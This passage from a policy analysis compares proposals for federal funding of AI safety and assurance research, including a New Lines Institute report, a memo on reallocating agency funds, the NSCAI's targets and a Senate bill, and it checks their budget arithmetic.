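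In a report for the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Carchidi asks for about $1.5 billion over five years, starting at $200 million and increasing each year. If the budget grew by the same amount each year, it would reach $400 million in the fifth (calculated here). The money would go to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, for uses where a failure could harm people or the environment. Carchidi wants the kind of guarantees engineers expect in aircraft, and is skeptical of visions of superintelligence. Most of this research would count as AI assurance, and a narrow definition of AI safety would probably exclude much of it.

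Carchidi gives no baseline for this research as a whole. This is a practical weakness because the plan asks a federal office to coordinate agencies' investments, and agencies could reach part of the $200 million by relabeling work they already fund. DARPA's CLARA program, for example, already combines machine learning with logical reasoning. Carchidi is more specific about one component, a new NSF institute costing $80 million to $100 million over five years. Carchidi puts this at $60 million to $80 million more than such institutes usually get, which implies that the usual amount is $20 million.

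Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security. On the 2025 request, that would be $166 million to $332 million (calculated here). A separate fellowship program, including its grants, would cost around $40 million a year, or $5 million to $10 million as a pilot. The memo does not estimate how much agencies already spend on assurance and security. If robustness already receives 6 percent of NSF's AI money, NSF could argue that it has met the 5 percent minimum, although Kraprayoon clearly wants money to move and has newer topics in mind, such as the behavior of AI agents.

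The largest figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government on AI policy. In 2021, it recommended doubling nondefense AI research funding every year, to $16 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $32 billion in 2026, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Annual doubling implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021 (calculated here), close to the $973.5 million requested for civilian agencies in 2020. That baseline covers all AI research, and the commission's target includes no fixed share for safety.

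CSIS compares the $32 billion target for 2026 with roughly $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research in 2025, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also puts actual investment at about a tenth of the target. However, the official $3.3 billion figure is a request and includes defense research. The civilian part is $2.6 billion, or about 8 percent of the target (calculated here). This correction makes the shortfall slightly larger but doesn't undermine the argument of either piece.

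At the low end, the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, a Senate bill, would authorize $10 million in total for fiscal years 2026 through 2030, an average of $2 million a year (calculated here). The Department of Homeland Security would run the bill's prize competitions and later report on gaps in interpretability and adversarial robustness research, but the bill would not require an account of what other agencies spend on these fields.

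The bill's $10 million has to last five years, while the $10 million figures for SLES and the AI Safety Institute are yearly. The bill's sum would also still need an appropriation. Americans for Responsible Innovation was urging Congress to pass the bill after July 2026, as a first step toward much larger federal support for assurance research. It argues in its article that philanthropy is too limited to fill the gap, but gives no figure for current federal spending.
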